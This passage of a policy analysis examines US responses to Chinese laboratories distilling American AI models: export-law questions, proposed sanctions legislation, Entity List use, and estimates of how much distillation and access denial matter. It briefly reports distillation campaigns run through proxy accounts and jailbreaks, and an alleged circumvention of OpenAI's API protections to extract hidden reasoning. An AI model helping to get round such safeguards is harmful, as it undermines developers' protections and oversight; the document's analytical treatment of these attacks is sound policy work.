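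None of the three commitments concerned who owned Anthropic's customers. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic's own rule again kept Chinese-controlled companies from buying it.

The episode may have made later government requests harder to refuse, because developers had watched a competitor lose its best product overnight. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for sharing new models with officials before release and had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that developers who didn't follow that process now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

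Foreign customers lost a product they were paying for, without warning, because of a letter sent to someone else. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, argued that the order hurt network defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners when the controls ended. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to consider open-weight models, according to Lawfare.

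Sakana and Palantir both had products to sell, and their marketing doesn't show how many customers left. But the order could weaken the American advantage it was supposed to protect. If a German manufacturer decided that American models were unreliable and switched to the strongest open-weight alternatives, which are Chinese, it would give Chinese developers users and perhaps revenue.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

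The Commerce Department had to apply American export law to a chatbot. That law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country. It also covers a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country.

In its letter to Anthropic, the department cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department can impose the licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. It had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips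 to China.

Neither power settles whether access to a model is an export. Under its old position on rented computing power, the department also did not count remote use of software as an export, as long as the customer didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might try to control: the model's parameters, its outputs, and access to it.

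Export law applies most easily to a model's parameters, because anyone who has them can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put them on the control list for the first time. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled innovation. Even in force, the rule would have done little to stop Chinese companies from using Claude through an API, since customers never receive the parameters. It was better suited to stopping a developer from sending a copy of them to a data centre abroad.

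Some outputs may themselves count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would not cover a hotel's booking enquiries or most of the programming help Chinese engineers want.

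Controlling all access is the broadest option and has the weakest legal support. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The government's likely response, according to the essay, is that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities, so access amounts to a transfer. The essay's counterargument is that giving foreigners in the United States object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

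The comparison is a good argument against an order covering all foreigners, because most of them will never distil anything. It is less convincing for a laboratory that has already sent millions of prompts through false accounts, because extraction is then more than a theoretical possibility. An order limited to such laboratories would also fit the military-intelligence regulation better, because that regulation names China, whereas under a worldwide ban the government would have to justify including countries such as Canada. The government would still need evidence of a link to military intelligence, and a court would have to accept that access is an export.

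Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover remote access to any item that export law already controls. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power today. That is weak evidence on its own, because the House's vote for a new bill can't settle what a 2018 law means. The bill might not be enough, because it would cover a model only if the model were already a controlled item, and the rule that put model parameters on the list is gone.

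The Treasury might also be able to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But the act also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a developer or customer could argue that this covers a chatbot's answers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, before the question was settled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a law that would give the government that power. Anthropic says it supports such a power if the process is transparent and fair. However, it would address dangerous models, not the separate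 problem of a rival laboratory having access to a safe one.

### Measures against the evaders

The other approach is to let developers choose their customers and to punish anyone who deceives them. The White House took a first step on April 23, 2026, with memorandum NSTM-4. In it, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation through proxy accounts and jailbreaks. It also acknowledged that the resulting models don't fully match the originals, though they score about as well on some benchmarks and cost less, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

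In the memorandum, the government promised to share information about attackers with American developers, help developers coordinate, and work with them on best practices. It also promised to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but did not commit to any penalties. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The joint advisory of September 2026 later gave developers some of the promised information.

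Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, went further on July 22 and publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The timing is a reason for some caution about the accusation. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and then from July 1, so Moonshot had at most about 24 days of public access before the accusation, and K3 was already out by then. A laboratory can collect many answers in that time and use them in the last stages of training, but they are unlikely to account for most of the model.

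The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require a more careful investigation. Its main steps, as Just Security describes them, are:

1. Within 180 days, the executive branch determines which entities have carried out extraction attacks on American frontier models and which have supplied the fraudulent accounts.
2. The government names them on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". It reports to Congress 30 days after the assessment and updates its findings every year for three years.
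3. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security and a committee of several departments decide by majority vote whether to add the named entities, and certain affiliates they majority-own, to the Entity List.
4. The president may use IEEPA to block the property of named entities, which would cut them off from most dealings with Americans.

The investigation would also have to establish how much distillation contributes to the laboratories' models, which the public record doesn't yet show. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031, which is a low price if the investigation answers that question.

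The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22, and The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, lists a vote by the full House as pending. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress on November 15 to pass it. Its best chance of passing by year's end is probably as part of the annual defence bill, a route Just Security identified in the spring. In October, members of both parties introduced a separate proposal that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

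### Which laboratories has the government listed?

The Commerce Department doesn't need the new bill to put a laboratory on the Entity List, but there is no sign that it had listed one for distillation by late November 2026. It had already listed two of the accused companies for other reasons, SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) in January 2025 over its alleged help to China's military.

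In 2025 a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. At the time of the approval, Anthropic had not yet made its accusations of February 2026, and the public case against DeepSeek was that it had supported China's military and intelligence services. S&P Global reported in July that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

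In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba itself was not among the seven. The department cited the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips. It did not assert that any diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out, and distillation played no part in the decision.

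Listing a laboratory might not oblige American developers to refuse it. The licence requirement applies only to things that export law covers, such as chips or controlled software. If answering a prompt is not an export, as the department maintained until June 2026, OpenAI could lawfully keep selling API access to a listed company. Many sellers would probably stop anyway, to be safe. Blocking sanctions under IEEPA would make the obligation to refuse much clearer, because they restrict payments and services as well as exports.

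### Would sanctions deter a laboratory?

The Just Security article argues that developers can't stop distillation alone, because the laboratories doing it gain a lot and lose little when Anthropic closes their accounts. It argues that only a government can impose penalties large enough to deter them, and proposes starting with the Entity List and moving on to IEEPA sanctions if the campaigns continue. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that has endorsed the bill, and Hansen argue that the United States would gain time or keep an advantage over China.

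The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let a campaign be worth $B$ to the laboratory and cost $c$ in accounts. If sanctions would cost the laboratory $S$ and it expects them with probability $p$, the threat deters the campaign when

$$p > \frac{B - c}{S}.$$

The same law could restrain Alibaba but have little effect on a smaller laboratory that has less to lose from sanctions. As an invented example, suppose the answers are worth $20 million and the accounts cost $750,000, as in the earlier estimate for Alibaba at $30 per account. A group with a large international business might lose $200 million from sanctions, so it should stop if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above about 10%. A laboratory that sells mostly in China might lose only $20 million, so it should continue unless it thinks the chance is above about 96%.

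The threat of being put on the Entity List has less force against companies already on it. Z.ai had been listed for more than a year when, by Anthropic's account, it ran its distillation campaigns in 2026. Its case shows that a listed company can still collect answers from American models and publish a strong open-weight model, and that deterring Z.ai would take a heavier penalty. The case didn't test whether a laboratory would stop distilling to avoid a listing, because Z.ai was listed for something else.

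The bill's sanctions are optional, which the Just Security author considers a strength. The president can threaten a laboratory, wait to see whether it closes its false accounts, and withhold the sanctions if it does. Automatic sanctions would leave the president nothing to bargain with. But the president can also trade the sanctions for something unrelated, such as a tariff agreement. The government has already shelved the DeepSeek listing and suspended the Affiliates Rule to protect relations with Beijing. A laboratory that has seen this may reasonably set $p$ quite low, and it won't change its behaviour if it doesn't believe the threat.

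### What sanctions would cost

American companies would bear part of the burden. After a listing, cloud providers, aggregators and sites that host models would have to check whether their customers were connected to the laboratory or its affiliates. Industry groups have already complained about this, especially on behalf of cloud companies. Companies making these checks would face the same difficulties with subsidiaries and borrowed identities that developers face now, but with legal penalties for mistakes.

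Products built on Chinese open-weight models are a harder case. An American start-up may have downloaded one of Moonshot's Kimi models, adapted it and sold the result to thousands of customers, as the model's licence allowed. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot's property, the start-up would need to know whether it could keep using its copy, accept updates or pay for support. Banning use of the existing copy would hurt the start-up more than Moonshot, which earns nothing when the start-up keeps a file it already has. Restricting payments for new services is easier to justify. The Treasury could allow existing uses through a general licence and give companies time to switch, as the Just Security article recommends.

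In April two House committees began investigating how American products use Chinese models, partly because they suspect that those models contain capabilities taken from American ones. Sanctions on a few laboratories would not remove such capabilities from circulation, because other Chinese laboratories can learn from the published parameters and techniques, and a penalty on Moonshot would not apply to a company that only downloaded its model.

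Beijing could also retaliate. When the DeepSeek report appeared in June, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the United States of abusing the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Five days later, China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies in response to a different American list, of firms with alleged military ties. The ten included several defence contractors and two companies the United States relies on to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the newspaper reported in *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). A president who sanctions a laboratory over distillation therefore risks Chinese retaliation against American manufacturers with no connection to AI.

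## Does denying access slow rival laboratories?

Refusing to serve a laboratory slows it down only if it needs American models' answers and can't get them another way. Suppose losing all of those answers would set the laboratory back by $D$ months, and refusal removes a fraction $r$ of the benefit it gets from them. The delay is then $r \times D$ months. If $D$ is six and $r$ is 10%, refusal delays the laboratory by about 18 days.

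The record of account bans suggests that $r$ is small, since Anthropic counted far more exchanges in mid-2026 than at the start of the year. Most public argument is about $D$, the value of distillation.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns. They also wrote that distillation makes the companies' development much faster and cheaper, but did not estimate how much time or money it saves.

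The scale of the campaigns is weak evidence for this claim. It shows that the companies want the answers, but the answers are cheap for a large laboratory. Alibaba might pay the $750,000 estimated earlier for its accounts even if the answers improved its model only slightly.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, gives two views of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the official's government was tightening controls on China at the time.

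Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on similar papers and concludes that distillation has become "essential" to the rise of Chinese models. The papers are good evidence that distillation is common, but they don't show how much worse the leading Chinese models would be without it.

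Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to research that American specialists recognise as original.

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that cutting off American models would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. He says they use distilled answers mainly to give a model a start on a new kind of problem. He says the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and that another model's attempts are a poor substitute. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, so he has an interest in defending the practice.

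Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, judged in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation can help Chinese laboratories but is not a crucial factor in their abilities. He thought the amount of distillation Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model, while DeepSeek's would have a negligible effect. His later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that distillation helps most when a laboratory enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

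### Counting the tokens

A rough count shows why people can look at the same campaign and disagree about whether it matters. DeepSeek reported that it pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek contained 5,000 tokens, they came to 0.75 billion tokens, or

$$\frac{0.75 \times 10^9}{14.8 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.005\%$$

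of that total.

Comparing the campaign with pretraining understates its importance. In pretraining, a model learns language and general knowledge by predicting ordinary text, which a laboratory can gather without Claude. Distilled answers are mostly used later, in fine-tuning, when the laboratory trains the model on worked examples of the behaviour it wants. Fine-tuning needs far less data: DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1, its reasoning model, and said that its own models had generated most of them.

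DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about a fifth of that number, and MiniMax's 13 million are 16 times as many. The comparison with R1 shows only scale, since Anthropic did not say that any of these exchanges helped to train R1.

| Campaign, by Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Tokens at 5,000 each | Compared with V3's pretraining | Compared with R1's fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.005% | 0.2 times |
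| Moonshot, disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 0.1% | 4 times |
| MiniMax, disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 65 billion | 0.4% | 16 times |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 61 billion | 0.4% | 15 times |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 755 billion | 5% | 189 times |

Lambert's verdict that DeepSeek's use was negligible therefore fits the February figure but not the July one.

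Assuming 5,000 tokens per exchange is cautious for coding work. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, whereas Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, which matches 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each.

Many exchanges would be useless for training because the answer was wrong, repeated another one, or was only a grade. But even if MiniMax discarded 90% of them, it would have kept 1.3 million, more than R1's whole set. Likewise, a developer that blocked 90% of MiniMax's exchanges would still have let through enough for a large fine-tuning set, so $r$ could be close to zero even when most exchanges are blocked.

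The volume of answers a laboratory collects is also a poor measure of how well it uses them. Lambert warns that a stronger teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse, and that teams building open models have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers. A smaller teacher often works better. Losing access to Claude might therefore set a laboratory back less than Claude's test scores suggest.

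### Which American models could have taught DeepSeek?

The advisory names twelve American models as sources for R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after R1's first release. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the list may refer to the updated versions.

| DeepSeek release | Date | American models on the list that were already available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" |
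| R1 | January 2025 | The same |
| R1, updated | May 28, 2025 | Also Claude 3.7, the two Gemini 2.5 previews and probably "GPT-4 Nano"; Claude Sonnet 4 was six days old |
| V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | All twelve |

Based on Epoch AI's release dates, only V3.2 could have drawn on the whole list. If it did, the agencies' end date of mid-2025 is wrong. If the list mainly concerns V3.2, it also provides little evidence about R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

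The advisory's list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher model for R1 because it was OpenAI's leading reasoning model during R1's development. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting round its API's protections to extract hidden reasoning. The advisory neither supports nor disproves that accusation.

Moonshot's list also has problems. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download for free, and GPT-3, a 2020 model that was far weaker than Moonshot's own models by the time the alleged campaign began in mid-2025. The GPT-3 entry may be a mistake for another model.

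The agencies' more important claim is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with significant data from Claude Fable 5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted 37 days between the launches of Fable 5 and K3. Fable was off the market for about half of that time, so it was available for roughly 18 days. Lambert concluded that Fable, as a teacher model, probably had no effect on K3.

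The two accounts may be compatible if Moonshot used Fable's answers only in a final round of fine-tuning. Moonshot could also have kept training between K3's launch on July 16 and the planned release of its parameters by July 27, or saved the answers for K3.1 Pro in November.

K3's overall score suggests that Moonshot didn't need Fable to reach that level. Raschka found that K3 was 95 days behind closed models when Moonshot published its parameters on July 27. That gap goes back to April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A closed model had therefore probably reached K3's level about seven weeks before Fable existed, and Moonshot could have distilled that model instead.

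### What experiments say about the gains

Experiments have found large gains from distillation, mostly for small models or narrow skills. The best-known results come from DeepSeek, which in 2025 fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI compares the models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
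|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning alone on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 47% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. This counts against Beren's view that laboratories could easily do without a teacher model. He is right that reinforcement learning can work without distilled examples, as an early version of R1 showed, but a small model did much better when trained on a large model's answers. The largest Chinese models are closer in ability to their American teachers, so they probably gain less from each answer.

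*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training a student model on a teacher's reasoning with training it on final answers alone. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini. On MATH, a harder test, it scored 11.25% after training on answers alone and 16.33% after training on reasoning from Claude, the best teacher. This small model learned a method for simple problems from the reasoning but improved little on hard ones.

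Summaries of the reasoning also helped in the experiment, though less than the full text. Anthropic's decision to show only summaries of Claude's reasoning therefore probably reduces the value of Claude's answers to a distiller without eliminating it.

Narrow skills are much easier to copy. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five frontier models scored passages in documents by how much attention readers would pay to them. An open-weight student model with 8 billion parameters, trained on those scores, matched the best of the five and kept 90% of the advantage that the five had when combined.

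The student's training set covered 10,000 documents, which took about 50,000 requests across the five models. At the average of 690 exchanges per account in Anthropic's February disclosure, about 70 accounts could have sent them all. A developer is unlikely to notice a campaign that small, so denying access offers little protection against a laboratory that wants only one narrow skill.

### From saved computing power to months of delay

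Epoch AI has made the most useful attempt to quantify how much distillation helps in building a whole model. It estimates that distillation lets a laboratory get close to broad frontier ability with several times less computing power, and that the reduction is much greater for narrow skills. It calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence comes from Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods behind that result.

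Even a several-fold saving would not make up for the chips that Chinese laboratories lack. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A laboratory also needs chips for its own reinforcement learning, no matter how many answers it has collected.

To turn a saving into time, suppose that a laboratory's effective computing power, counting both new chips and better methods, grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If it suddenly needs $k$ times as much computing power for the same result, it falls behind by

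$$12 \times \frac{\log k}{\log g} \text{ months}.$$

If distillation gives a threefold saving and growth is tenfold a year, losing distillation entirely would delay a rival laboratory by about 5.7 months. That would more than double the current open-weight lag. If bans and ownership rules only reduced the saving from 3 times to 2.5 times, the delay would be about one month. Both the growth rate and the saving are assumptions, but the example shows that denying access can be nearly useless even when distillation is valuable.

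The laboratory could also make up some of the loss. Beren argues that it could pay Chinese experts to write the worked examples, as American laboratories pay experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields. This is slower and more expensive than asking Claude. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback, and that independent laboratories would suffer most because large companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's video and records of how people use Xiaomi's devices.

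If that is right, refusing access would hinder Moonshot or MiniMax more than Alibaba. Independent laboratories also publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so the case for using refusal to lengthen the open-weight lag would be stronger.

A delay could matter more if American companies slowed down to work on safety. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, people and data from what they derive from the United States. A laboratory that depends on copying American companies would slow down when they did, whereas one with its own research could overtake them. Schaeffer and his co-author think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a good deal and is easier to fix than something like espionage.

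### Has the lag grown since the refusals began?

If denying access worked well, one might expect open-weight models to have fallen further behind since Anthropic adopted its ownership rule in September 2025. Estimates differ on whether they have.

The average lag in Epoch AI's series rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months in early 2026, while the lag in Raschka's series fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's figures describe single releases, so one unusually good model can change the trend. Neither series shows what the lag would have been without the rule.

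The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US agency, found a larger gap. Using its own set of benchmarks, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. That figure is for one laboratory's model, not for whichever open model was best at the time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, including closed ones, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

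The timing of China's progress gives some reason to doubt that distillation explains most of it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates the gap between the Chinese and US frontiers from Epoch AI's index of model ability. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or just as the campaigns in the advisory began, which the agencies date to "at least late 2024". Earlier distillation could still have contributed, since ByteDance was using GPT's outputs in 2023.

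A later comparison in the SCSP report puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5 points. The gap shrank again while Anthropic's counts of distillation rose. Better research or more rented chips could also have narrowed it, and SCSP warns that benchmarks can't separate a laboratory's own progress from gains from distillation.

Lags in particular skills don't clearly show that refusal slows rivals. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's safeguards made Z.ai give up on using Fable as a teacher. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in that field. These results could mean that open models lag more where developers guard their answers. But Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in understanding how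 to assemble IKEA furniture, which no developer refuses to explain.

### How refusal can help the laboratories it targets

A company that can't buy Claude may buy from Moonshot or Z.ai instead. Suppose Chinese developers received $200 million of the revenue that Anthropic expected to lose under its ownership rule. If they kept 20% after the cost of serving those customers, they would have $40 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would nearly pay for the earlier example of 9,600 chips running for 90 days. The true amount could be much smaller, because many of those customers can switch to GPT or Gemini, or download an open-weight model for free.

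A programmer who switches from Claude to a Chinese coding tool may also give its developer the same kind of coding records that pass through relays, which the developer can collect without breaking any region restriction.

Demand for Chinese models is growing for other reasons too, which makes the effect of refusal hard to isolate. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. American companies can buy Claude, so refusal can't explain their choice.

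Refusal may also push a laboratory to develop its own methods. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs, AsiaOne reports. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If both are right, a partly effective refusal has a drawback, because it gives laboratories a reason to end their dependence while they can still get the models' answers.

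Open releases weaken refusal further. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, described by Just Security, argues that other Chinese laboratories take up capabilities extracted by a few, through published techniques and open-weight models. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of keeping out each of six laboratories, and the chances are independent. It keeps out all six with a probability of only

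$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%.$$

In any of the other outcomes, at least one laboratory has the answers and can publish a model that the others may learn from. Those laboratories would get the capabilities later and in a weaker form, so denying them access still has some effect.

The capabilities can even return to the United States. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Thinking Machines could do this lawfully, whereas American developers' terms forbid using GPT or Claude in the same way. Sequoia invests in AI companies, some of which would benefit from looser terms.

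A laboratory denied access can still train on the outputs of the best open-weight model, which was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026. Collections of Claude's reasoning also circulate on Hugging Face, as Qian found, and closing accounts doesn't remove them. Denying access can withhold only what the newest closed models would teach beyond these sources.

Denying access could slow a laboratory even if it didn't affect distillation, because the laboratory's engineers also use American models to write software. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Claude Code to generate, analyse and refine code for internal projects. Losing it would make those engineers somewhat slower, but they could switch to an open-weight coding model, and nobody has published an estimate of how much they would slow down.

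### Why nobody has isolated the effect of refusal

A study of the effect of denying access would need a laboratory that had really lost it, and neither outsiders nor Anthropic can reliably identify one. Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 is a poor natural experiment. Nobody could use the model for 18 days, but that was too short to have a noticeable effect on a new model's release date, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale.

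Laboratories also keep their training data secret, so researchers can't tell how many distilled answers were used to train a model. Some models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's answers. This suggests that some of their training data came from Claude, but it doesn't show how much they gained from it.

Other things changed at the same time as the refusals. Between September 2025 and December 2026, Chinese laboratories rented more chips abroad, the United States changed its export rules, and American developers released better models. A new Claude model widens the gap in scores on the day it comes out, even if nothing has changed at Chinese laboratories. A Chinese company can also lengthen the open-weight lag by keeping its best model closed, and Epoch AI noted signs that Alibaba was starting to do this.

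Researchers could measure the value of distillation more directly by training two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one with answers from Claude and one without, and comparing them on private tests. A team that publishes its data and methods, as Olmo's does, could run this experiment at moderate scale if Anthropic allowed it. To estimate the effect of denying access, researchers would also need to know how many useful answers a barred laboratory still gets. That evidence is split between the developers' account records and the laboratory's own files.
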